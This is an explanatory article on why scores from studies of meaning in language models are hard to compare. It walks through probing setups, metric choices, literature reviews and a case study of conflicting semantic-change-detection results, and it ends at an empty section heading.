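# Why studies of meaning in language models are hard to compare: models, datasets and measurement setups

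## How meaning in a language model is measured

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from other words in a text, either the next word or one that the developers have blanked out. It isn't explicitly taught what words mean, but researchers have spent years studying what such networks represent about the meanings of words and sentences. They mostly report their findings as scores, such as the accuracy of a classifier or a correlation with human ratings. These scores are hard to compare because two studies of "semantics" usually differ in the model, the test material and several small decisions about how to turn a text into a number, and any of these differences can affect the results.

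### Tokens, layers and training

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* that the most widely used scheme is based on text compression and ignores word stems and endings.

The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every token's vector based on other tokens, so "bank" in a sentence about loans ends up with a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about fishing. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation, or hidden state. Older methods such as word2vec gave each word one vector for all its uses, which researchers now call a static vector. BERT, a Google model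 from 2018 that much of this research relies on, has 12 layers in its smaller version. The more recent Qwen3-32B has 64.

Models differ in which other tokens a layer can use to compute a token's vector. An encoder such as BERT uses the whole text, while a decoder such as GPT uses only the tokens that came before. In the sentence "They sat on the bank and watched the river", "river" comes after "bank", so it can affect the vector for "bank" in an encoder but not in a decoder.

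Developers train a model in up to three stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large body of text. Further training on one task, such as answering questions, produces a fine-tuned model, and further training to follow instructions produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. The later stages change the model's representations. *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning* (Pavlick, 2022) reviews evidence that fine-tuning specialises the top layers for the task and leaves less linguistic information in them, so a pretrained model's score may not apply to its fine-tuned versions.

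### Three ways to get a score

A probe is a small classifier or regression that takes a frozen model's representations as input and predicts some property of the word or sentence. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) used static vectors to predict broad classes of meaning, such as "location" from the vector for "Nairobi". Researchers train the probe on some examples and test it on others. If it does well on the new examples, they usually conclude that the representations contain the information. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov writes the score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where f is the model, D_O the data that trained it, g the probe, and D_P the data for training and testing the probe. The score can change with any of these four, as well as with the choice of layer.

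In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, for example, Diera and Scherp (2026) drew 1,000 word pairs from the lexical database WordNet for each of four relations (synonym, antonym, more general term, more specific term) and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into short neutral sentences, averaged each sentence's token vectors, and trained a linear probe at every layer to classify the relation. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder, the probes reached 91% on antonyms and 72% on synonyms.

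Comparing word vectors with human judgments needs no classifier. People rate how similar two words are, and the researcher computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The following example uses invented figures.

| Word pair | Human rating (0 to 10) | Cosine | Human rank | Model rank |
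|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup, mug | 9.1 | 0.81 | 1 | 2 |
| doctor, nurse | 7.0 | 0.84 | 2 | 1 |
| bread, butter | 6.2 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 |
| king, cabbage | 0.5 | 0.42 | 4 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation compares the two rankings. With n pairs and a difference d between the two ranks of each pair, and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

The score depends only on the order of the cosines, so a model whose cosines all fell between 0.90 and 0.95 could still get a perfect 1. Researchers call this an intrinsic evaluation because it tests the vectors themselves, not an application that uses them.

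It is also possible to leave the internals alone and score what the model puts out. The usual material is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is a tree". A decoder gives every token a probability in view of the tokens before it, and the product of these is the string probability:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

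The model gets the item right if it assigns the sensible sentence a higher probability. With an encoder, the researcher can blank out the last word and compare the probabilities of "bird" and "tree" in the gap. Pavlick describes a similar test by Allyson Ettinger, in which BERT always ranked the right category above alternatives like "tree", at least for typical members of the category. BERT also produced "bird" after "A robin is not a", so its perfect score applies only to the affirmative sentences.

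The other way to use outputs is metalinguistic prompting, in which the researcher puts both sentences into a prompt, asks the model which one makes more sense, and scores the reply. The wording of the question can therefore affect the score.

### What counts as semantics

Pavlick notes that linguists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have not agreed on a definition of semantic structure, so studies of language models use different evidence for it. Some test word sense, such as which meaning of "bank" a sentence uses. Others test lexical relations, such as whether a "beagle" is a kind of "dog", or semantic roles, such as whether the man does the seeing in "The man saw the elephant" and in "The man was seen by the elephant". Entailment tests check whether one statement follows from another, as "the woman is shorter than the man" follows from "the man is taller than the woman". Plausibility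 tests check whether a sentence describes something likely to happen. López-Otal and colleagues also discuss idioms, negation, and dates and quantities under this heading.

The categories overlap in practice. One of Ettinger's tests gives BERT sentences about a restaurant owner who forgot which customer the waitress had served, or which waitress the customer had served. BERT assigned a higher probability to the expected completion 86% of the time. The test could be classed as measuring semantic roles or plausibility, and a model might succeed by using either.

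Studies in the same category can use different tests. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, also studied relations between word senses. They gave 17 large language models two dictionary definitions, in both orders, and asked them to name the relation. The models generally performed poorly. This result and Diera and Scherp's 91% on antonyms can both be true, presumably even of the same model. Diera and Scherp trained their probe on some 4,000 labelled word pairs and tested what a classifier can extract from the vectors. Cao and colleagues tested what a model can say when asked, giving it definitions in place of words and either five worked examples or none.

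Word sense is also measured in two ways. In word sense disambiguation, the model picks a word's meaning from a list. In the Word-in-Context task, it gets two sentences and decides, without a list, whether the word means the same in both. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, argue that the missing list changes the task because the model isn't told how fine a distinction to draw. For example, the dataset treats the "club" that somebody joins to play tennis and the "club" that votes to raise its fees as having the same meaning. A model that separates the sporting association from the decision-making body is marked wrong, even though it hasn't misunderstood either sentence.

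### One word through a whole measurement

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's representation of "bank" distinguishes a financial institution from the side of a river. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2020) tested this as part of a study of 20 ambiguous nouns in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, which supplies real values for most of the choices the researcher would have to make.

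The study used two sizes of BERT and a closely related model, ALBERT. It supplied one Wikipedia sentence at a time as context, although its definition of the task also allows a short phrase or a whole document.

Some studies instead use a single vector for each word. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026), which examines properties of words such as concreteness, compares three extraction methods: the word on its own, the word inside the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word bank?", and an average over 50 sentences from the web. All three combine the two senses of "bank" in one vector. In the training sentences of Loureiro and colleagues, "bank" refers to a financial institution 1,061 times and to a riverside 46 times. If the proportions on the web are similar, about two of the 50 sentences would use the river sense, and the average would in effect be a vector for the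 financial institution.

Researchers must also choose how to represent a word that the tokenizer splits into pieces. "Bank" is probably a single token, but a longer word such as "riverbank" may not be. Both teams average the vectors of the pieces. An alternative is to use the last piece's vector, which in a decoder is the only one that draws on the whole word.

The researcher then chooses which of the model's layers to use. Loureiro and colleagues sum the last four, a convention from an experiment on recognising names in the original BERT paper. After their own check of the layers, they called this choice sensible, if not optimal.

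They then average again over sentences, so that all the financial uses of "bank" in the training data give one vector and all the riverside uses give another. They assign a new "bank" the sense whose average is nearest. This is a distance method, whereas a linear classifier on the same vectors would be a probe. They also fine-tune BERT on the labelled sentences, but that changes the model and so measures how well it can learn the distinction instead.

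The dataset determines which senses a probe has to distinguish. CoarseWSD-20, the dataset from Loureiro and colleagues, has two senses of "bank". They point out that in the dataset of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, "bank" mainly carries the label "location", whether the text is about money or water, so a probe could label the word correctly without separating the two senses. WordNet's distinctions are too fine. It lists eight senses of the noun "star", two of which differ in whether the star is visible from Earth at night.

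The last choice is the metric, which makes a large difference for "bank". Of the 455 test sentences, 433 use the financial sense. A rule that always answers "financial" is therefore right 95.2% of the time, which in this case is also its micro-F1, a score that weights every sentence equally. Macro-F1 instead averages the F1 scores of the senses, each the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so that every sense has equal weight. The rule scores 97.5 for the financial sense and 0 for the riverside sense, so its macro-F1 is 48.8. The fine-tuned BERT-Large scores 99.3 on micro-F1 and 95.6 on macro-F1, so it beats the rule by about 4 points on the first metric and about 47 on the second.

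A few options at each step multiply quickly.

| Choice | Options counted here | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Context | the sentence; the sentence with the text around it | 2 |
| Word pieces | average of the pieces; last piece | 2 |
| Layer | last; sum of the last four; best single layer | 3 |
| Averaging | three labelled sentences per sense; all of them | 2 |
| Probe or distance | nearest average; linear classifier; small neural network | 3 |
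| Metric | micro-F1; macro-F1 | 2 |

That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144 setups for one model and one dataset. Loureiro and colleagues used three models and built a second test set from other sources. In that set, the senses of "bank" split 34 to 14, so always choosing the more common sense would score only 71%. By a conservative count, three models and two datasets give 864 ways to measure the same thing about the same word.

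Measuring meaning with prompts involves its own choices. Zhou and colleagues varied the task, whether the prompt listed candidate senses, and whether the model had to explain itself before answering. On "bank" alone, scores for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct ranged from 50.0% (chance) to 96.7%.

### When two scores are comparable

Two scores from different studies are comparable with respect to a factor, such as the model, layer or dataset, when only that factor can explain the gap between them. The surest way to achieve this is to keep everything else the same. If something else differs, researchers have to show that it doesn't affect the scores, or that its effect is smaller than the gap.

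With the nearest-average method, BERT-Base scores 99.6% on the word "bank" and BERT-Large scores 99.8%. The sentences and the setup are the same, so the scores can be used to compare the two models. But they differ by only one sentence out of 455, which is too small a difference to show that either model is better.

Pavlick gives an example involving verbs that allow two constructions, as in "spray the wall with paint" and "spray paint onto the wall". One team found that BERT generalises from one construction to the other. An earlier team had reported performance at chance for several classes of verbs, but it used a less standard sentence encoder and a different task. Pavlick calls the two findings difficult to compare. Neither refutes the other, since both the model and the task differed.

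How much comparability a study needs depends on what it claims. A study claiming only that a model encodes a property doesn't need a second model, but it does need a baseline for its score. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The baseline might be the score from always giving the most common answer, or the score of a probe on static vectors or on the same network with random weights, which can do surprisingly well. Corrected scores such as selectivity, which subtracts the probe's score on random labels, serve the same purpose. Belinkov still thinks absolute claims about the quality of representations are hard to make. A well-controlled positive result holds regardless of the setups used in other studies, but a negative result shows only that one particular setup failed to find the property.

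To claim that one model encodes a property better than another, a researcher needs to use the same dataset, setup and metric for both, but identical settings can still favour one model. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the last fifth of the layers contained the best layer in about 7% of cases for encoders and under 1% for decoders, so a rule like "use the final layers" probably lowers decoders' scores more. Letting each model use its best layer can favour models with more layers, because the maximum of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the maximum of a few. Diera and Scherp report such peak scores alongside the averages, and their models include Llama 3.1, with 32 layers, and Pythia-70M, the smallest, with 6. Belinkov also stresses that developers train different models on different texts, so a gap between two finished models may be due to their training data rather than their architecture.

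A claim that a property sits at a certain layer compares layers within one model, but it still depends on how the vectors are extracted and how the scores are summarized. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the extraction method changes the shape of the curve of scores across layers. Both they and Diera and Scherp summarize this curve with a "center of mass", an average layer position in which better-scoring layers weigh more. Diera and Scherp weight each layer by its accuracy, while Tikhomirova and Wulff weight it by how far its score exceeds that of the worst layer. For a network with three layers at positions 0, 0.5 and 1 and scores of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, weighting by the raw scores gives a center of 0.51, in the middle of the network, while weighting by the excess over the worst layer gives 0.83, near the top. Diera and Scherp's centers are all near 0.5, which is also what a completely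 flat curve would give.

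## What surveys of the literature show about models, tasks and definitions

Researchers can directly compare two published scores only if the studies overlap, for example by testing the same property. Counts from several reviews of the literature on language models' linguistic abilities suggest that such overlap is rare.

### Few models and scattered tasks

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, in *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, counted probing studies before building their benchmark. They searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023, mostly from the main conferences on language processing, for "probe" and "probing". They kept the 493 papers that used one of these words in the title, at least ten times in the text, or in the abstract and at least five times in the text. They then dropped papers that used the word in another sense, such as one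 about hash tables, and added some well-known studies the search had missed, which left 274.

These studies cover 289 tasks and 161 models, and the tasks come from all areas of linguistics, not just semantics. Researchers had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks and RoBERTa, a close variant of BERT, on 42%. Only one other model had been tested on more than 20%. The most popular task, part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), had been tried on only 23% of the models. No other task had been tried on more than 20%.

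A full grid of 289 tasks and 161 models has 46,529 cells. If only one task was tested on more than a fifth of the models, at most about a fifth of the cells can contain a score, and the real share is probably much lower. The largest guaranteed overlap is between BERT and RoBERTa, which were tested on 72% and 42% of the tasks and so must share at least 14%, or about 40 tasks. Two models tested on 20% of the tasks each might share none. Even a shared task doesn't guarantee a direct comparison, because the counts combine all the studies. One team may have tested BERT and another RoBERTa, using a different layer and probe.

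Since so many studies include BERT, it's tempting to use it as a common reference point. The following figures are invented.

| Model | Score in study 1 | Score in study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80 | 70 |
| Model X | 84 | not tested |
| Model Y | not tested | 75 |

X scores 9 points higher than Y, but X beats BERT by 4 points and Y beats it by 5, so Y is slightly ahead relative to BERT. Comparing each model with BERT is better, but it assumes that study 2's setup lowers every model's score by the same 10 points. That often won't be true, because a setup can favour one kind of model, as always using the final layers probably does.

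Waldis and colleagues also sorted the studies by purpose and found that only 12.5% were mainly about probing methods. Those studies used 24 models and 36 tasks between them, so much of the advice on how to probe properly comes from a small set of model and task combinations.

In 2023, the literature had almost nothing on newer models, including Llama 2 and the instruction-tuned models, and later reviews found only slow change. López-Otal and colleagues, whose search ran to October 2024, list 122 of their 160 papers under BERT and its single-language variants, 13 under GPT-2 and none under Llama. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, searched up to July 2025 and collected 3,074 results from 337 articles. Their review is about syntax and its border with semantics, so it covers little of word meaning, but it's the most careful attempt so far to combine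 results from different studies. They found that 59% of the studies tested only encoders, 28% only decoders, and 13% both.

They also report that 30% of the results concern BERT, or 58% with its variants. According to their appendix, these are percentages of 609 counts, with each model counted once per study, rather than of the 3,074 individual results. General statements in this literature about what "language models" represent are therefore mostly about BERT, a model from 2018, and its variants, and are weak evidence about the large decoders behind current chatbots.

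### Where one review's semantics is another's syntax

Reviewers have to classify studies by topic before they can count them. *Probing for Compositionality in LLMs* (Marro, 2025) reviews 21 probing studies related to how word meanings combine into the meaning of a sentence or text. Several phenomena appear in this review and the other three, but the reviewers classify them differently.

| Phenomenon | Waldis and colleagues | López-Otal and colleagues | Marro | Graichen and colleagues |
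|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | reasoning | semantics | border of syntax and semantics | syntax |
| Tense | semantics | morphology | border of syntax and semantics | syntax |
| Coreference (which words refer to the same thing) | discourse | semantics, with some pronoun studies under syntax | border of syntax and semantics | syntax |
| Metaphor | semantics | semantics | discourse and pragmatics | outside the review |

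None of these choices is a mistake, since a test of negation can be about syntax (whether "not" is in the right place) or reasoning (what follows from a negated sentence). Waldis and colleagues mostly keep the category that the original study used, so their headings partly reflect how 33 different sources classified their tests.

Negative polarity items are words like "ever", which are fine in "The truck hasn't ever tipped over" but not in "The truck has ever tipped over". Graichen and colleagues count them as syntax and say that the Holmes benchmark puts them under semantics, but the written list in the Holmes appendix puts them under syntax.

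People also disagreed about which papers belong in a review. López-Otal and colleagues had two people judge whether each candidate paper dealt with linguistic knowledge inside a pretrained model. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These decisions affect the findings on semantics. López-Otal and colleagues classify 82 of the papers they surveyed as semantic and 113 as syntactic (a paper can be in both groups). They conclude that models represent word meaning fairly well overall. BERT separates the senses of ambiguous words in English, French, Spanish and Greek. Models trained on only one of these languages do better than multilingual BERT, perhaps because the multilingual tokenizer suits English best. BERT also distinguishes literal from figurative uses of idioms. But some studies found semantic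 information weaker than syntactic information, and results on negation conflict.

Studies of negation can measure different things. One team looked for information about a negation's scope, the part of the sentence it applies to, and could locate it in particular layers of the smaller BERT and RoBERTa models but not clearly in the larger versions. Another team compared the vectors of the same words in "The boy played the piano" and "The boy did not play the piano", found that they differed more than expected, and took this as a bad sign. But a model that represents negation has to change something, and it isn't obvious that the vector for "piano" should stay the same. The two results don't contradict each other, because the first is about finding a negation's scope and the second is about keeping word meanings stable.

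The reviewed papers also disagree about layers. They mostly agree that the lower layers contain information about individual words, but they place "semantics" in the lower, middle or upper layers, or across the whole network. This may be partly because they define the term differently. In a study by Chronis and Erk, the seventh of BERT's 12 layers was best for semantic similarity and the twelfth was best for relatedness. "Cup" and "mug" are similar, while "cup" and "coffee" are only related. A reviewer who counts both as "word meaning" would get conflicting answers from the same study.

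### Sorting studies by their raw scores

Marro also grades the results by F1 score. A "good" result is above 90 and no other study disagrees with it, "moderate" is between 70 and 90, "fair" is below 70, and "poor" is below 60, so the last two overlap. Labelling names and recognising semantic roles are graded good, relations between words moderate, logical operators such as "and" fair, and negation poor. Marro reads this as a gradual decline in performance from word meaning to the meaning of whole statements and conversations.

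An F1 score of 65 would be "fair" whether a task has two labels or 20, but the improvement over random guessing would differ. With two equally common labels, guessing scores about 50, so 65 covers 30% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. With 20 equally common labels, guessing scores about 5, so 65 covers 63% of that distance.

How scores are averaged can matter even more. The earlier rule that always answers "financial" for "bank" uses no language model, yet by these thresholds its performance is good on micro-F1 and poor on macro-F1.

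Results from the Holmes benchmark suggest that this is a practical problem. Datasets with many labels, such as those for part-of-speech tagging, cluster around a raw score of 0.3, while those with two labels score between 0.6 and 0.9. Most of this gap disappears when Waldis and colleagues calculate selectivity, which corrects for performance on random labels. Selectivity ranges from about 0.1 to 0.4 for the first group and 0.2 to 0.5 for the second.

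Marro's own table also lists the properties of predicates, roughly what a verb implies about its participants, as "good" in a study by Tenney and colleagues that used edge probing, but "fair" in a study by Chen and Gao that used vertex probing. The table doesn't show whether the method, the data or the model is responsible for the difference.

The decline from simple to complex meaning is also partly a difference between those two studies' results. Tenney and colleagues are among the sources for all four "good" entries, and Chen and Gao are the only source for the "poor" entries on negation and on monotonicity (whether a statement stays true when a word in it becomes more general or more specific).

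Some of the differences in the table may still be real. A study of BERT by Jawahar and colleagues appears in all four grades: good on the grammatical units of a sentence, moderate on tense, fair on the organisation of a text, and poor on spotting a word that doesn't fit. This is better evidence than the table as a whole because the team and the model stay the same, but each task still needs a baseline. Marro mentions that joining static word vectors together works about as well as a transformer, or better, for some properties of conversation, and a table of F1 scores doesn't show this.

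The reviewers also sometimes disagree about what a study found. López-Otal and colleagues cite a paper by Choenni and Shutova as a positive result on syntax, while Marro puts that paper's results on grammatical organisation in the band below 70. These descriptions could both be accurate, since a probe can do much better than chance and still score under 70.

### Adjusting for differences with a regression

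Graichen and colleagues also had scores from very different tests, but they used a statistical model to deal with this. They took more than 1,500 accuracy scores from 76 studies in 113 languages, leaving out benchmarks, and fitted a mixed-effects regression. In simplified form it is

score = b₀ + b(phenomenon) + b(model type) + b(language support) + u(model) + v(study) + error

The terms written with b are fixed effects, the differences the researchers wanted to estimate. Language support is a rating of how many digital resources a language has. The other two terms are random effects, which adjust the predicted score up or down for each model (u) and each study (v). The regression assumes that these adjustments vary around zero. If a study used easy sentences and all its scores are 10 points higher than the other terms predict, the regression attributes most of the surplus to v, which reduces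 the study's influence on the estimates for the phenomena it tested.

In the regression, each step up in language support adds about 6.5 points. Parts of speech are 12 points above the average phenomenon, and agreement (as in "she walks") is 11 above. Negation and argument structure (which participants a verb allows) are both 9 below. Graichen and colleagues say this supports the view that models do better on formal grammar than on grammar that involves meaning, although they call the evidence more mixed than on BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs.

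The study term corrects only for factors that shift all of a study's scores together. It can't correct for a setup that favours encoders over decoders, because the equation gives each study one adjustment for both. It also works best when a study tests several models or phenomena. If a team tests only GPT-2 on only negation and gets 60%, the low score could be due to the model, the phenomenon or the sentences. The regression uses other studies to divide the shortfall among them, on the assumption that a study's difficulty is unrelated to what it tests. If researchers tend to write harder sentences for negation than for agreement, the estimate for negation will include some of that extra difficulty.

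Of the articles in the review, 62% tested only one category of phenomena and 87% tested only one type of model. A single study supplied 77% of the scores for agreement. Graichen and colleagues suspect that models do well on BLiMP's ellipsis items (ellipsis is leaving out words that the listener can fill in) because the errors in them are easy to notice. They also point out that "agreement" includes both easy cases, such as "that chair" against "that chairs", and hard ones in which the words that must agree are far apart.

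Differences between model types may be easier to detect when all the models are scored on the same test. In a separate regression on 134 average BLiMP scores, decoders scored 8.9 points lower than encoders, with a standard error of about 2, after adjusting for the amount of training data. In the larger regression, decoders scored 1.8 points higher with a standard error of 3, so there was no detectable difference. The regressions also differ in their languages and phenomena, so the common test may not be the only reason for the contrast. But a real difference of several points could easily be obscured by the variation among 76 different ways of testing. The BLiMP result doesn't extend to models above a billion parameters, because the reviewed papers only had scores for decoders at that size.

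The measured difference between "form" and "meaning" also depends on the definitions from the previous section. In a rough calculation, the average estimate for the four phenomena closest to meaning (negation, argument structure, coreference, and ellipsis with related constructions) differs by about 7 points from the average for parts of speech, agreement, sentence structure and hierarchy. Moving negation out of the first group, as Waldis and colleagues would by calling it reasoning, removes about a quarter of that difference, leaving about 5 points.

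Reviews are good at showing what the literature lacks, such as work on decoders, work on languages other than English, or studies that test both types of model. They can also show that scores vary with some factor, but they usually can't show why two particular scores differ, because the original studies didn't hold the rest of the setup constant.

### Results that never reach a review

Many papers report too little detail to be useful later. Graichen and colleagues found 25 papers with English BLiMP scores, but only 11 gave scores for each category, while the other 14 gave just the overall average. Leaving out the category scores loses fairly little for most categories, since models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The exception is quantifiers, words and phrases like "no" and "fewer than six", where models' rankings are only weakly to moderately related to their rankings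 in other categories. A reader interested in meaning would probably want the quantifier scores more than most others.

Other results are missing from the literature because of publication bias, the tendency for positive findings to be published more often than negative ones. Graichen and colleagues checked 147 studies that used probing and found that 85% reported recovering syntactic information. They acknowledge that publication bias may have raised this figure, but they didn't measure by how much, and neither did any of the other reviews.

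Selective publication could have a large effect. Suppose researchers try 100 probing experiments and 60 succeed. If they publish 90% of the successes and 25% of the failures, the literature contains 54 positive results and 10 negative ones, a success rate of 84%. These figures are invented, but they show that a published success rate of 85% is compatible with a much lower rate across all experiments.

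Probing seems especially prone to selective reporting because a failed probe is hard to interpret. Marro argues that failures are more informative than successes, since a model that had carried out some computation should have left traces of it. This argument holds only if the probe would have found those traces. A team with a negative result may well suspect its choice of layer or classifier, adjust the setup until something works, and then report only the version that worked.

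The reviewers' selection criteria can add to the problem. López-Otal and colleagues excluded papers with fewer than three citations, which made about 5,580 search results more manageable but probably removed more null results than positive ones. Graichen and colleagues included preprints but left out theses, which are more likely to report unsuccessful experiments.

The reviews tend to agree with each other, but this adds little support for their conclusions because they are not fully independent. Graichen and colleagues found some of their articles through the reference lists of six earlier reviews, including the one by López-Otal and colleagues. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, conclude largely from the Holmes results that models are better at form than at meaning. If the original studies left out their failures,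 those failures will also be missing from the reviews that draw on them.

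## A case in which published scores for the same method disagree

The original papers sometimes show why two particular scores differ, which reviews usually can't. In research on how words change their meaning over time, five published scores for what looked like one method range from 0.489 to 0.706. Most of the five scores come from different methods, but part of the gap remains unexplained.

### Ranking words by how much they changed

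SemEval is a series of competitions in which teams test their systems on shared data. Task 1 of 2020 covered English, German, Latin and Swedish. For each language, the teams got texts from two periods and a list of target words. The English texts date from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010, and the English list has 37 words. In the subtask that researchers now call graded change detection, systems rank the words by how much their meaning changed. "Plane", which used to be mainly a geometry term and now usually means an aircraft, is at the top of the human ranking, and "tree" is near the bottom.

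To produce that ranking, annotators judged how closely related the two uses of a word were in many pairs of uses. Agreement between the English annotators was only about 0.52. The organisers then grouped the uses into clusters, treated each cluster as a sense, and measured how much the proportions of the senses differed between the periods. A system's score is the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the human one. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, point out that the human ranking also depends on the clustering procedure and its thresholds.

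Most systems that use BERT or a similar model first compute a vector for every use of the target word. Call the vectors from the first period a₁ … aₙ and those from the second b₁ … bₘ. Average pairwise distance (APD) compares every use in one period with every use in the other:

APD = (1 / nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

Prototype distance (PRT) first averages the vectors within each period, giving μ₁ and μ₂, and then compares the two averages:

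PRT = 1 − cos(μ₁, μ₂)

The two measures can disagree about the same word. In this invented example, every use in sense A has the vector (1, 0) and every use in sense B has the vector (0, 1).

| What happens to the word | First period | Second period | APD | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its one sense | A, A | A, A | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps both its senses | A, B | A, B | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gains a second sense | A, A | A, B | 0.5 | 0.29 |
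| Swaps one sense for another | A, A | B, B | 1 | 1 |

APD doesn't distinguish a word that has always had two senses from one that has just gained its second. If all the vectors have length 1, APD equals 1 − ‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖ cos(μ₁, μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors for the two periods. These averages get shorter as a word's uses become more varied, so APD partly measures this variety.

This also happens with real words. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, averaged APD and PRT and applied the result to 690 English words over five decades. "Cell" got its highest score, 0.695, between the 1990s and the 2000s, when the mobile phone sense became common. But the average score for all words and decades was about 0.70, so "cell" scored slightly below average despite its new sense.

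### Five scores under one label

Periti and Tahmasebi (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, report that one study got 0.706 on English with pretrained BERT and APD, while others typically got between 0.4 and 0.6 (for example, 0.489, 0.514, 0.546 and 0.571). They write that the disparity "cannot currently be explained".

They also list many ways setups in this literature vary. Some researchers use every occurrence of a target word, some take a sample, and some use only the sentences that the annotators saw. The English benchmark has 37 targets in its original version and 46 in a later one. Some researchers use only the model's last layer, some join the last four, and some add up all the layers. Some fine-tune the model on the historical texts first. Some also lemmatise the texts (replace each word with its dictionary form) or filter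 out names.

The papers behind the five scores differ in most of these respects. The lowest score comes from *Slangvolution* (Keidar, Opedal and colleagues, 2022), a study of slang that used the SemEval words to choose its measure. The 0.514 seems to come from *Do Not Fire the Linguist* (Giulianelli, Kutuzov and Pivovarova, 2022). Periti and Tahmasebi attribute it to a 2020 paper with the same first author, but that paper used a different list of words. The other three scores come from *UiO-UvA at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Kutuzov and Giulianelli, 2020), *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues, 2021) and *The Finer They Get* (Zhou, Tahmasebi and Dubossarsky, 2023).

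| Score | Study | Model | Layers | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.489 | Keidar and colleagues | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on Urban Dictionary | sum of all | vectors reduced to 100 dimensions; a mix of two distances |
| 0.514 | Giulianelli and colleagues | XLM-R (multilingual), fine-tuned on the historical texts | sum of all | all uses in the texts |
| 0.546 | Kutuzov and Giulianelli | BERT, fine-tuned on the historical texts | last | all uses; lemmatised texts |
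| 0.571 | Laicher and colleagues | BERT, pretrained only | average of last four | only the annotated uses |
| 0.706 | Zhou, Tahmasebi and Dubossarsky | BERT, pretrained only | last | all uses; texts not lemmatised |

Only the last two rows use pretrained BERT with plain APD. Of the other three, two don't use BERT and one uses a fine-tuned version. A label as short as "BERT and APD" easily omits such details. For example, when Kutuzov and colleagues reprinted the 0.546 in their table, they called the method "BERT APD" and left out the fine-tuning.

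The same problem affects scores that agree. Two teams reported similar scores, 0.546 and 0.571, but one fine-tuned the model and lemmatised the texts and the other did neither. The effects of these changes could have cancelled out, so the similar scores may not confirm each other.

Some of the scores also come from the best of several setups that a team tried on the same 37 words. Keidar and colleagues' model scored 0.345 before they reduced the number of dimensions in its vectors, and they then chose the setup that scored best. Kutuzov and Giulianelli's official entry, which used the older model ELMo with PRT, scored only 0.136 on English. After the deadline they reached 0.605 with a fine-tuned ELMo and APD, but they acknowledge that they could choose this combination only because they already knew the test data.

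### What could explain the 0.706

That leaves 0.571 and 0.706. Laicher and colleagues also tried the last layer alone, as in the higher-scoring study, and got 0.566, so the layer isn't the reason. Lemmatising isn't either, since neither score involves it. (It lowered Laicher and colleagues' English score from 0.571 to 0.493, so it may be part of the reason why the 0.546 is low.)

Capitalization is unlikely to explain the different scores, although Laicher and colleagues used a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters and the other team used one that doesn't. Periti and Tahmasebi later ran the version that doesn't, using its last layer and only the annotated uses, and got 0.563. This isn't a perfect check, because they had 46 targets instead of 37.

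The main remaining difference is which uses of each word went into the calculation. Laicher and colleagues expected the annotated uses to match the human scores more closely, because the scores are based on those uses, but the study that used all occurrences did better. A larger sample might give steadier averages, or the two studies might have collected different kinds of uses.

The instructions in *LSC AGG*, the code that Zhou, Tahmasebi and Dubossarsky released, point to the unlemmatised texts and a target list without parts of speech. The official English targets specify the part of speech, so "land" means only the noun. If the program searches for each target's written form, it will include the verb in "they land tomorrow" and may miss plurals such as "planes". Phan-Tat and colleagues also found many errors in the official tags in the lemmatised texts. For instance, "without landing"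 had become "without land", with "land" tagged as a noun.

A few misplaced words could explain the gap between 0.566 and 0.706, though this is only a guess. With 37 words, and ignoring ties, a word ranked d places out of position lowers the Spearman correlation by 6d² / (37 × 1,368). *Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings* (Card, 2023) gives a real example from a different method, which ranked "ounce" last when the annotators had put it 11th. That 26-place error lowers the correlation by 0.08, so two errors of that size would more than account for the gap.

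### The rerun under equal conditions

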